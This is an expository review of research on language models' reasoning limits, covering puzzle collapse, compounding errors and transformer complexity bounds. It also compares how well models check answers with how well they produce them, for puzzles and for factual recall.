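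Familiarity also mattered within a calculation. Dziri and colleagues found that the partial calculations needed for a test problem had appeared more often in training if the model got the problem right than if it got it wrong. This is only a correlation, and the common partial calculations may also have been the easy ones. In another test, the model was trained on worked solutions and then given four-digit by two-digit products, a size missing from those solutions. In 82.3% of its correct answers, the working contained at least one mistake. GPT-4 did something similar with ciphers, writing the wrong letters and then the right word.

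Dziri and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for why accuracy should fall with size. For steps that follow one another, they suppose that each fails with probability ε, and that a wrong result becomes right again at the next step with probability at most c. If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) × sₙ₋₁ + c

and over a long calculation the upper limit on accuracy approaches c / (c + ε). With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 0.01%, that limit is about 1%. With a recovery rate of 20%, it is about 95%. The bleak conclusion therefore depends on recovery being much rarer than error, which is a less safe assumption for reasoning-trained models that go back and correct their work.

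### Long towers and short crossings

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested such models on four puzzles. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens per answer, collected 25 answers at each puzzle size, and used a program to check every move. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
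| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ᴺ − 1 | 7 to 9 disks (127 to 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers by sliding and jumping forward | (N + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take N actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is there | No simple formula | About 3 pairs (11 moves) |
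| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to N | By 30 blocks |

Within each puzzle, accuracy fell as N grew and eventually reached zero. The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles got harder, but shortened them near the point where accuracy reached zero, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

Across puzzles, the number of moves was a poor predictor of difficulty. Claude almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, and that how hard a puzzle is for a model depends on its training text as well as on computation. They did not count examples, but inferred that they were rare from the model's failure. Three pairs with a boat for two is also the classic size of an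 old puzzle about jealous husbands, so the underlying problem is familiar even if the version with actors and agents may not be.

The puzzles also differ in what each move requires. Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule that gives every move, whereas someone without a method for River Crossing has to search. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't rely on familiarity. It argues that a puzzle's learnability depends on how local the effects of a move are, how many moves are available, and how fast the solution grows.

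Even when Shojaee and colleagues included the standard recursive procedure in the Tower of Hanoi prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This suggests that the models probably struggled to carry out the moves rather than to discover the rule. The same test on Checker Jumping is weaker evidence, because the procedure in that prompt was a trial-and-error search, and the model still had to find most of the solution itself.

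### Output limits and impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, objected that the experiment measured the ability to write out long answers more than the ability to reason. At about 10 tokens per move, a 13-disk solution would not fit into 64,000 tokens. Some models also stopped early, and their output gave avoiding a long answer as the reason.

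The token limit can't explain failures on eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models typically made an illegal or wrong move after about 40 of the 255 moves, rather than simply stopping. They also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) ran Tower of Hanoi with a limit of 30,000 tokens, which no answer reached.

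Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This shows that the models knew the method. But asking for the program makes the task both smaller and more familiar, because the recursive program is a common programming exercise a few lines long, while the solution it prints has 32,767 moves.

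Lawsen also objected, correctly, that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' answers to these unsolvable puzzles as failures. They later dropped those sizes and pointed out that the models had already failed with three pairs.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each setting. They split Tower of Hanoi into a series of requests, each for the next few moves, and the model still failed at about eight disks. They conclude that the length of the answer was not the whole problem. But splitting the task doesn't reduce the number of moves that have to be right, so small errors could still add up.

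On solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini did well with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and worst with five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier because two pairs can cross in a boat for four and one pair can bring it back, so no actor leaves their agent. Repeating this moves all 100 pairs in 197 crossings and needs no planning. A boat for three cannot hold two pairs, so some actors and agents have to separate, and with five pairs there are very few safe ways to do it.

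This is some of the best puzzle evidence against the strong claim. Published examples with 100 pairs are surely rarer than those with five, yet the model did better on the larger and simpler puzzle. Nobody has counted the examples, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that exposure to similar patterns may have helped. But the large puzzle is also simple because a model can repeat the same pattern a hundred times. Gemini also solved the three-pair puzzle easily, so not all reasoning-trained models of 2025 shared the failures that Shojaee and colleagues saw at that size.

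*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) later made memorised solutions less likely by numbering the disks in a random order instead of by size. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves increased. The paper attributes the collapse to many small random errors, not to a failure of reasoning.

However, Claude's error rate per move apparently rose with the number of disks. With eight disks, its first mistake came after about 40 or 50 moves, which suggests an error rate of roughly 2% per move. At that rate, Claude would have solved only about half of the five-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. The need to keep track of more disks could explain the increase, as could the scarcity of written solutions for large towers.

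*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles and included GPT-5 Pro. It also describes a sharp collapse in performance once a solution becomes too long for a model to keep track of. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Those models can probably solve much larger puzzles before they fail, and they can avoid writing out the moves if they are allowed to run code.

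### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Some limits on the size of problem a model can solve don't depend on its training text. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each new token. A layer does many calculations at once, but the layers run one after another. For each token, the model can therefore do only a fixed number of steps that build on earlier ones, however long the input is.

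Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the input lists which two cups to swap at each turn. The effect of each swap depends on where the previous one left the ball. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, whose work Dziri and colleagues cite, proved that in one pass a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, provided its numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the input. Roughly, TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. Most specialists expect that this problem, with lists of any length, lies outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

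If they are right, no amount of training text would let a given transformer track every such list in one pass. It could memorise particular lists, but with ten possible swaps at each turn, there are already 10²⁰ lists of 20 turns. Complexity therefore matters here however familiar the game is. The limit applies to a single model given ever longer lists, so a model with more layers might still manage any particular length.

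Multiplication, by contrast, lies within TC⁰. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that transformers can in principle express every task in their study. GPT-4's mistakes at multiplication therefore reflect what it learned, not a proven limit on what a transformer can compute.

A chain of thought loosens the limit because the model can write down where the ball is after each swap and read that note before handling the next. The number of dependent steps it can carry out then grows with the number of tokens it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a chain proportional in length to the list is enough for problems like the cup game. If the chain's length can be any polynomial in the input's length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. The model is then limited by the chain's length and the errors in it. Writing out the solution for 20 disks still takes at least 1,048,575 moves,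 regardless of what the model read in training.

Current models are still quite limited without a chain of thought. *Think Fast* (2026) tested them on questions that require following a series of links and found that the best models could reliably follow five or six. This result applies to the models tested and does not establish a formal limit.

### Two measures of familiarity that predicted nothing

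In some tests, a direct measure of familiarity has failed to predict performance. This is another reason, besides problem size, to doubt that familiarity alone determines how easy a task is for a model.

*Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (Yu, Sie and colleagues, 2020) tested three early models, GPT-2, BERT and Transformer-XL, on ten grammatical tasks. Each model assigned probabilities to pairs of sentences such as "The cat walks" and "The cat walk", and a noun scored well if the grammatical sentence got a much higher probability. The tests covered about 700 to 900 nouns per model, with 500 sets of sentences for each noun and task. Some nouns appeared in text more than 10,000 times as often as others, but frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation in scores.

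One likely explanation is that a model needs only a few examples to learn whether a noun is singular or plural, so a million examples help no more than a hundred. The grammatical patterns themselves were common whichever noun they contained, so the result shows that the benefit of familiarity can level off, not that a model can do without it. Different models also tended to do well on the same nouns, so something besides frequency in how those nouns appear in text probably matters.

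In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) asked GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 about the effects of 40 real policies. The models were right in 79.6% of 8,000 trials, and a study's citation count did not predict whether they got its result right. One of the hardest cases, which the models got right only 39% of the time, was a famous study that found parents collected their children late from daycare more often when they were fined for it.

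This null result is weaker than it looks, because all 40 studies were chosen partly for being prominent enough to be in the training text. That leaves little room to compare familiar studies with obscure ones. The estimated odds ratio was 1.08 (p = 0.84). These figures imply that multiplying a study's citations by about 2.7 could plausibly halve the odds of a correct answer or more than double them. Citations also measure only how familiar the study is. A model has probably read much more text in which fines discourage people than text about this exception, so familiarity may have favoured the wrong answer.

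### Thirty-one moves against eleven

Familiarity and size can both matter if familiarity affects how often a model gets a step wrong and size determines how many steps it must get right. Suppose a model makes the correct move 99.8% of the time in a familiar puzzle and 80% of the time in an unfamiliar one. These rates are invented, but the move counts are from Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing.

| Puzzle | Moves | Chance of a correct solution |
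|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, three pairs | 11 | 0.80¹¹ = 9% |
| Familiar, five disks | 31 | 0.998³¹ = 94% |
| Familiar, eight disks | 255 | 0.998²⁵⁵ = 60% |
| Familiar, eleven disks | 2,047 | 0.998²⁰⁴⁷ = 2% |

Neither the number of moves nor familiarity alone predicts how well the model does. It does far better on the familiar puzzle with 31 moves than on the unfamiliar one with 11, but by eleven disks the familiar puzzle is the harder of the two.

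More practice could lower the error rate, but in Tower of Hanoi the benefit is small. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so halving the error rate to 0.1% gives the model the same 60% chance on nine disks that it had on eight. Ten more disks would need an error rate about a thousand times lower. In River Crossing with a boat for four, where crossings grow in proportion to the number of pairs, halving the error rate would let the model handle about twice as many pairs.

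## Checking graph colourings, plans and Hamiltonian cycles

Checking a solution to a puzzle often takes far fewer steps than finding one. If models fail at large puzzles because they must get many steps right, complexity theory therefore predicts that they will recognise solutions they couldn't have found. Stechly and colleagues tested this in 2024 by giving GPT-4 three kinds of puzzle whose answers a simple program can check perfectly.

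The three tasks were graph colouring, Game of 24 and the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld. In Game of 24, a player combines four numbers, such as 1, 1, 4 and 6, with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Checking an answer takes three operations. Checking a Blocksworld plan means following it action by action to confirm that every move is legal and that the last one reaches the goal.

GPT-4 judged both correct and incorrect solutions. In the colouring task, it saw five colourings for each of 100 graphs: a valid one, one with a mistake, one with too many colours, a random one and one GPT-4 had produced. The main prompts did not ask it to reason step by step.

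| Puzzle | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% (320 of 3,071) | 20.7% (213 of 1,029) |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% (25 of 382) | 95.8% (113 of 118) |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% (64 of 345) | 15.5% (24 of 155) |

GPT-4 judged 72.4% of the colourings correctly, but rejecting all of them would have scored 76.4%, because most were invalid. It accepted 4.2% of the valid colourings and 6.5% of the invalid ones, so its approval was not evidence that a colouring was valid. It did much better on the other two puzzles. The Blocksworld figures are less certain, because the paper reports an accuracy of 71.8% while its error counts imply 82.4%.

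### Seventeen comparisons

An example from the paper's appendix shows how little work a check involves. The graph has 14 vertices, numbered 0 to 13, and 17 edges. In its second attempt at colouring it, GPT-4 gave colour 1 to vertices 0, 1, 5, 6 and 10, colour 2 to vertices 2, 3, 4, 7 and 11, and colour 3 to the rest. The complete check follows.

| Edge | Colours | Edge | Colours | Edge | Colours |
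|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 1, 2 | 3–8 | 2, 3 | 7–10 | 2, 1 |
| 0–8 | 1, 3 | 3–11 | **2, 2** | 7–13 | 2, 3 |
| 0–9 | 1, 3 | 3–12 | 2, 3 | 9–11 | 3, 2 |
| 0–11 | 1, 2 | 4–12 | 2, 3 | 10–13 | 1, 3 |
| 1–13 | 1, 3 | 5–11 | 1, 2 | 11–13 | 2, 3 |
| 2–9 | 2, 3 | 6–9 | 1, 3 | | |

Only the edge between vertices 3 and 11 broke the rule that connected vertices must have different colours, and changing vertex 3 to colour 1 would have solved the puzzle. GPT-4 rejected the colouring but missed this edge. It blamed three edges that aren't in the graph, between 2 and 3, 7 and 11, and 9 and 13, although the vertices in each pair do share a colour. In its next attempt, it recoloured ten of the 14 vertices and broke the rule at two edges instead of one.

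The scoring in the first table would count that rejection as correct. The same problem appeared in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected 70 of 100 plans with an impossible action but correctly explained the error in only eight.

GPT-4's most common mistake in checking colourings was inventing edges. When it judged 100 valid colourings, its criticisms cited a nonexistent edge in 72 cases and gave the wrong colour for a vertex in 29. The theoretical limits on what a transformer can compute in a single pass do not explain these mistakes, because each edge can be checked independently of the others.

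### Self-critique against a sound checker

Stechly and colleagues then had GPT-4 solve puzzles and check its own answers. If it rejected an answer, they added its criticism to the next prompt and GPT-4 tried again, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, they replaced GPT-4's check with a program that never makes a mistake. The table shows the percentage of 100 puzzles solved.

| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 checks | Program checks and reports the first error | Program checks 15 attempts, no feedback |
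|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |

When GPT-4 checked its own graph colourings, it rejected nearly all the correct ones and usually ended with a wrong answer. Self-checking helped in Blocksworld, where its verdicts were more accurate.

Suppose a fraction p of a solver's answers are right, and a checker accepts a fraction T of the right answers and F of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

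pT / [pT + (1 − p)F]

This is higher than p only if T is greater than F. With p at 16% and GPT-4's rates for colouring, it is 11%, so even a simple filter based on GPT-4's verdicts would have made the answers worse.

The paper concludes that the content of the feedback mattered little, since repeated attempts with no feedback did about as well. That is true of graph colouring but not of Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved 60% of the puzzles when the program reported only that its plan was wrong, and 87% when the program also identified the first error.

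### Learning to check Hamiltonian cycles

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along a graph's edges that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to the start. Deciding whether a graph has one is NP-complete, but checking a proposed cycle through n vertices only requires confirming that no vertex repeats and that each of the n steps follows an edge.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Pythia-1B, to check proposed Hamiltonian cycles. Each training example described a graph and gave two orderings of its vertices, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. Both orderings listed every vertex once, so the model had to use the edges to tell which was the cycle.

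The training turned Pythia into a reward model, which gives each answer a score. One version calculated the score from the model's internal representation of the graph and the answer. The other used the probability that the model would write the answer itself:

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the graph, y is the ordering, π is the trained model's probability, π₀ is the original model's, and β is a positive constant. Training pushed the score of the valid ordering above that of the invalid one.

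On new graphs, the first version ranked the valid ordering higher 98.0% of the time, and the second did so 99.3% of the time. The second version can also write answers, but it never produced a correct Hamiltonian cycle, even for the graphs it had trained on.

This is possible because the score depends on how much the probability of an answer has changed, not on how large it is. Suppose the original model writes a correct cycle once in a billion attempts. If training doubles that probability and barely changes the probability of incorrect cycles, correct cycles score β ln 2 and incorrect ones about zero. The score then separates the two perfectly, but the model would still need about 500 million attempts to produce a correct cycle. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can separate right answers from wrong ones by any margin δ while the total probability of the right answers grows by a factor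 of at most exp(δ/β).

A model can therefore learn to check solutions without learning to find them. The experiment is weaker evidence that checking is easier to learn than solving, because the training rewarded the model for ranking the valid cycle above the invalid one, not for writing valid cycles often. It would be fairer to also train a second copy of the model to write the same cycles and compare the two.

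Choosing the better of two orderings is also easier than judging a single candidate, as GPT-4 had to do with colourings. It is especially easy if the invalid ordering uses many nonexistent edges, because a rough count is then enough to identify it. Still, a model with a billion parameters learned the check from examples but could not use that skill to produce solutions.

### Which tasks show a gap

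Most models get no such training for a particular puzzle. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how much models gain from checking their own answers using only what they learned from general text. They tested base models, which have not yet been tuned to follow instructions, and collected 128 answers to each question.

The generation–verification gap is the accuracy of the answers a model keeps after checking, minus its accuracy before checking. It measures the practical benefit of checking rather than skill at checking. The relative gap divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement, because a model that is already 99% accurate can gain only one percentage point. If accuracy on a question rises from 60% to 70%, the gap is 10 percentage points and the relative gap is 25%.

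On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models gained little or nothing from most kinds of check. With some kinds, such as scoring each answer after written reasoning, the relative gap grew steadily with training compute, but the absolute gap did not. On factual questions, the gap was close to zero at every model size.

The Sudoku results were less expected. In the 4 × 4 version, every row, column and 2 × 2 block must contain the digits 1 to 4, so checking a solution means checking 12 groups of four cells. These are the results for the Qwen-2 models.

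| Parameters | Puzzles solved | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.66% | −0.09 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62% | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 2.09% | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 8.82% | 16.99 |

The low solving rates do not explain why the smaller models gained nothing. If the 7-billion-parameter model had accepted 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, about 16% of the accepted answers would have been right, instead of 2%. Its checks evidently did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

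Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training data included examples of people checking mathematics but not Sudoku, so only the largest model could work out how to check Sudoku. This applies the familiarity explanation to checking, but they proposed it after seeing the results and did not count examples of either kind of checking. The largest model may simply have been better at following a list of rules. Complexity theory does not help much here, because only 288 valid grids of this size exist and solving one also takes little computation.

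### Hard problems and convincing mistakes

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and checkers. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Every checker reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. The study measured a problem's difficulty by the average rate at which the 15 models solved it.

Checkers accepted more of the right answers as problems became easier, but their success at catching wrong answers showed no clear trend. The checkers sometimes solved the problem themselves and compared answers instead of following the solution line by line. Examples in the paper suggest that this is why they rejected more right answers on hard problems, where their own answers were more likely to be wrong. A model that checks this way loses the advantage that complexity theory predicts for checking over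 solving, because it still has to solve the problem.

The solver's strength mainly affected how easily its mistakes were caught. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every solver had made at least one mistake, so the gap does not come from comparing easy problems with hard ones. They found that weak solvers often contradicted themselves, while strong ones built a consistent argument on an early error.

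Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking answers to problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, however, checking accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, levelled off at about 65% even as the models became better at solving.

### Checking another model's answers

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used 37 models and nine tasks to compare three arrangements, in which a model checked its own answers, those of another model in the same family, or those of a model from a different family. They measured the benefit of checking as the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the solver's original accuracy.

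Checking helped most when a model checked answers from another model family, and least when it checked its own. Models accepted each other's mistakes more often when their solutions were more similar. If two models tend to make the same error, the checker may repeat it instead of detecting it.

In two Qwen families, training models to reason made them better solvers but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. They benefited less from checking their own work, although they became more useful for checking answers from other model families.

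This seems to conflict with the growing relative gap that Song and colleagues found, but they tested older models that had no such training. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models already check their work while solving, so a second check adds little. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama3 and Qwen2.5. These percentages don't measure how often a check found a mistake.

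Checking helped more on mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT than on tests of knowledge. In 3SAT, the solver sets each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that every part of the formula holds. The 3SAT result fits the complexity account, because finding such an assignment can take exponential time with known methods, while checking one takes a single pass.

Matrix multiplication is harder to interpret. Mathematicians have known a shortcut for checking matrix products since the 1970s, although Lu and colleagues write that there is none. To check that A × B = C, one can choose a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. For 10 × 10 matrices, this takes about 300 multiplications instead of 1,000, and repeating it makes a missed error unlikely. For 3 × 3 matrices, it saves no multiplications. It would be interesting to know whether models ever use this method, which can take less computation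 than multiplying the matrices again but is much less familiar.

### Does the gap widen with capability?

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *UQ* that language models are better at judging answers to hard questions than at answering them. They used questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts. OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% of them correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy. Across the models they tested, accuracy at judging rose faster than accuracy at answering.

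Comparing these two percentages is misleading, because when most answers are wrong, a checker can score well by rejecting nearly everything. In a later test of their checking methods, only about 13% of the answers were right, judging from the published rates. Rejecting every answer would have scored 87%, more than the 85.4% scored by their best combination of checks.

When given a simple request to judge an answer, o3-mini accepted about 97% of the right answers and 87% of the wrong ones, while o3 accepted 78% and 45%. The gap between the two rates was 10 points for o3-mini and 34 for o3, so the stronger model was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This supports the claim that checking improves with capability, though it does not show that checking improves faster than solving.

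A model can be better than another at solving problems but worse at checking answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more of the questions correctly than o3, but o3 checked answers better with a simple prompt. All these comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier.

### Unfamiliarity, carelessness or bias

GPT-4's trouble with colourings might come from unfamiliarity with the check, mistakes in carrying out its steps, or a general tendency to accept or reject answers.

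The best evidence that unfamiliarity makes checking harder comes from a disguised version of Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but replaces the names of the actions and conditions with unrelated words. An action called "succumb", for example, requires a condition called "pain". Checking a plan takes the same steps in both versions, but Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly rejected 97% of valid plans in the disguised version, compared with 15% in ordinary Blocksworld. It also accepted almost no bad plans, so it was rejecting nearly everything.

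The request was the same in both versions, so the difference comes from the content, not the format. But the new names are misleading as well as unfamiliar, and ordinary Blocksworld lets a model use what it knows about real blocks. Meaningless invented names would make a cleaner test.

Careless execution could also produce many false rejections. A checker that wrongly objects to 12% of correctly coloured edges will reject about 95% of valid colourings of a 24-edge graph, since 0.88²⁴ is about 5%. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it wrongly rejected 60% of valid colourings, compared with 96% without this reasoning. A 60% rejection rate would correspond to an error rate of just under 4% per edge. In Game of 24, where a check takes only three operations, written reasoning reduced false rejections from 21% to 4% and nearly eliminated false acceptances.

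This pattern fits mistakes that accumulate over a longer check, but GPT-4 also invented edges, and someone going carelessly through a list of edges would be more likely to miss one than to invent one. The invented edges suggest that GPT-4 often looked for vertices of the same colour and then wrote a typical criticism about them, perhaps without ever trying to go through the list.

Better checks also did not help the self-critique loop for colouring, which still solved 0% of the puzzles with written reasoning. This is puzzling because GPT-4 got 16% of colourings right at the first attempt, and at the measured rate of acceptance the loop should have solved about 6% of the puzzles. Perhaps GPT-4 was worse at recognising its own valid colourings than the other valid ones in the test.

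A bias towards acceptance cannot explain the colouring results, since GPT-4 rejected almost everything. Such a bias fits many later results better, such as Qwen2.5-72B accepting 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers. Even there, it is only part of the explanation, because a stricter checker rejects more right answers as well as more wrong ones. When Nie and colleagues used a stricter series of checks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its accuracy rose from 22% to 73%, but the share of right answers it accepted fell from 91% to 16%.

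## Factual questions: accepting a right answer and producing one

Naming the capital of France requires no search. A person either remembers that it is Paris or doesn't, and checking the statement "Paris is the capital of France" relies on the same memory. The effort of searching for a solution therefore can't explain why a model would be better at accepting a fact than at producing it. Davidson and colleagues still found this difference, using invented facts like the one about Hoibalbali and the disease it cures.

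### Learning about Hoibalbali

Davidson and colleagues created 25 facts in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded statements, for a total of 1,500 sentences. They trained two models from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) on these sentences, one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion.

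After each pass through the sentences, the researchers tested the models with open and yes-or-no questions. To stop a model from scoring well by always answering yes, they asked both whether a proposed answer was correct and whether it was incorrect.

All eight models learned to judge the facts before they could produce them. For part of training, a model could judge well above chance while producing almost no right answers. This gap usually closed with more training, although the smaller Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end. The training loss, which measures how well a model predicts the training sentences, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

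The ability to judge also lasted longer. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences, accuracy at producing the invented answers collapsed. Accuracy at judging fell more gradually before levelling off, and it stayed higher in the larger models.

In a third experiment, the researchers replaced the answer to each fact in the training sentences and continued training. The models soon produced only the new answer, but they accepted both the new and old answers, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. Accepting both can be correct, since a disease can have two cures, but it is a mistake when the fact can have only one answer, such as who currently holds an office. Even then, the training sentences never stated that the old answer had become wrong, so the models had no direct evidence against it.

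The judging test may have been fairly easy. Its control questions checked that models weren't accepting the new names everywhere. They paired an invented cure with a real disease, asking for example whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. A model can reject that from what it already knows about malaria. To accept the true statement, it may only need to recognise that two strange names have appeared together. Pairing an invented disease with the wrong invented cure would be a harder test, but Davidson and colleagues avoided it because such a question has no clearly defined answer. Using facts that can have only one answer would solve this problem.

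The experiment shows that a model can apply an existing skill at judging to new content, but not that it can judge without practice. Although the training sentences contained no questions, Davidson and colleagues started from models that companies had already tuned to follow instructions, because a model that can't follow a question will fail whether or not it has learned the fact. How much practice the models had at judging depends on how often people write such questions and answers, which these experiments did not measure.

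### Basketball scores from 2013

Davidson and colleagues then tested commercial models on three kinds of real fact from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. They expected training text to cover the share index most and the lottery least, and to cover recent events more than old ones. To make wrong statements, they changed the share index by up to 2%, the basketball scores by 1 to 10 points, and two of the five main lottery numbers by up to 20.

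With very little coverage, models could neither produce nor judge the facts. With more coverage, they could judge many facts that they couldn't produce, and with a lot, they could do both. The share index reached this last stage at earlier dates than basketball did, and the lottery never fully reached it.

Comparing the three kinds of fact is a rough test of familiarity because they differ in more than coverage. A lottery draw consists of several unrelated numbers, while a share index is usually close to its value the day before. Comparing old and recent events of the same kind is a fairer test, although Davidson and colleagues assumed that recent events had more coverage and did not count how much each had.

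Basketball games from around 2013 fell into the middle regime for GPT 5.4. The model produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, GPT 5.4 would accept only the right score 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, assuming its judgments of the two scores are independent. It would accept both about 10% of the time and neither about 18% of the time.

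### How much of the gap is guessing

The figures for producing and judging are hard to compare directly. Someone who knows nothing about basketball will judge half of a balanced set of statements correctly but almost never guess a final score. If a model either knows a fact or guesses, and knows a share k of them, its accuracy at judging will be

k + (1 − k) / 2

This remains true if the model guesses "yes" most of the time, because its gains on the right statements are offset by its losses on the wrong ones. GPT 5.4 judged 84% of the 2013-era statements correctly on average, which gives k = 2 × 0.84 − 1 = 0.68. The gap between judging and producing is then 18 points instead of 34, with a margin of error of roughly ten points.

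The gap almost disappears when averaged over all three kinds of fact and all the years. The last column of the table applies this correction to the published figures.

| Model | Produces the answer | Judges correctly | Judging, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 64% |
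| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 34% |

Davidson and colleagues define their own correction, which subtracts 50 points, but they don't apply it to the gaps they report for these models. They conclude that the gap is wider in smaller models. The uncorrected gap grows from 28 points in GPT 5.4 to 33 in the mini version, but guessing could explain the increase, since it keeps accuracy at judging near 50% however little a model knows. The smallest version, GPT 5.4 nano, answered no open questions correctly and refused most of those about facts with little coverage. It never refused to judge a statement, but it judged only 39% correctly.

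Guessing can't explain why models in the experiment with invented facts judged answers well above chance but could produce almost none, and it doesn't fully explain the basketball gap. Partial memory could account for both. Someone who remembers only that a birthday is in March has a 1 in 31 chance of producing the date, but will accept the right date every time and reject 334 of the 364 wrong dates, or 92%. Judging needs less information than producing, as long as most wrong answers are far from the right one.

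Partial memory may also explain why Song and colleagues found almost no gain when models checked their own answers to factual questions. Each model had to judge its own mistakes, which are likely to be the wrong answers it finds most convincing, and these are harder to reject than a basketball score changed at random. This is a simpler explanation than the one Davidson and colleagues suggest, which is that the models had seen those facts often enough to produce and judge them equally well. Their explanation would require the models to have answered most of the questions correctly.

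### A poodle is a kind of mammal

A second possible cause of the gap is that people rarely write some right answers, so models rarely produce them. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared how likely models were to produce an answer with how strongly they accepted it. Gemma-2-2B, a small model, confidently answered yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal. But it gave "mammal" a low probability as the next word after "A poodle is a kind of", compared with other answers it accepted just as confidently. People are much more likely to end that sentence with "dog".

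The model also did the opposite, producing a right answer but rejecting it when asked. Its most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", which is botanically correct, but it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit.

*RankAlign* measures the gap between judging and producing answers by correlating a model's scores on the two tasks across many possible answers, including ones the model would hardly ever give. The training method, also called RankAlign, trains a model to rank answers the same way in both tasks. It raised the correlation by an average of 31.8 points, where 100 is perfect agreement.

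Training that increased agreement sometimes lowered accuracy. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, training raised Gemma's correlation on right answers from 19 to 57, but the share of right answers it accepted fell from 64% to 40%. It also became much less likely to produce the right answers. The Llama models lost little accuracy at producing answers. A model that learns to judge answers by how likely it is to produce them may learn to reject right answers because they are uncommon.

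### Helium and oganesson

In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived a way to remove the effect of how common an answer is. One of their examples is a request to name a noble gas. Helium is one, and they also count oganesson, an artificial element that few people ever mention. A good judge should accept both answers, but a model that writes like people will nearly always say helium.

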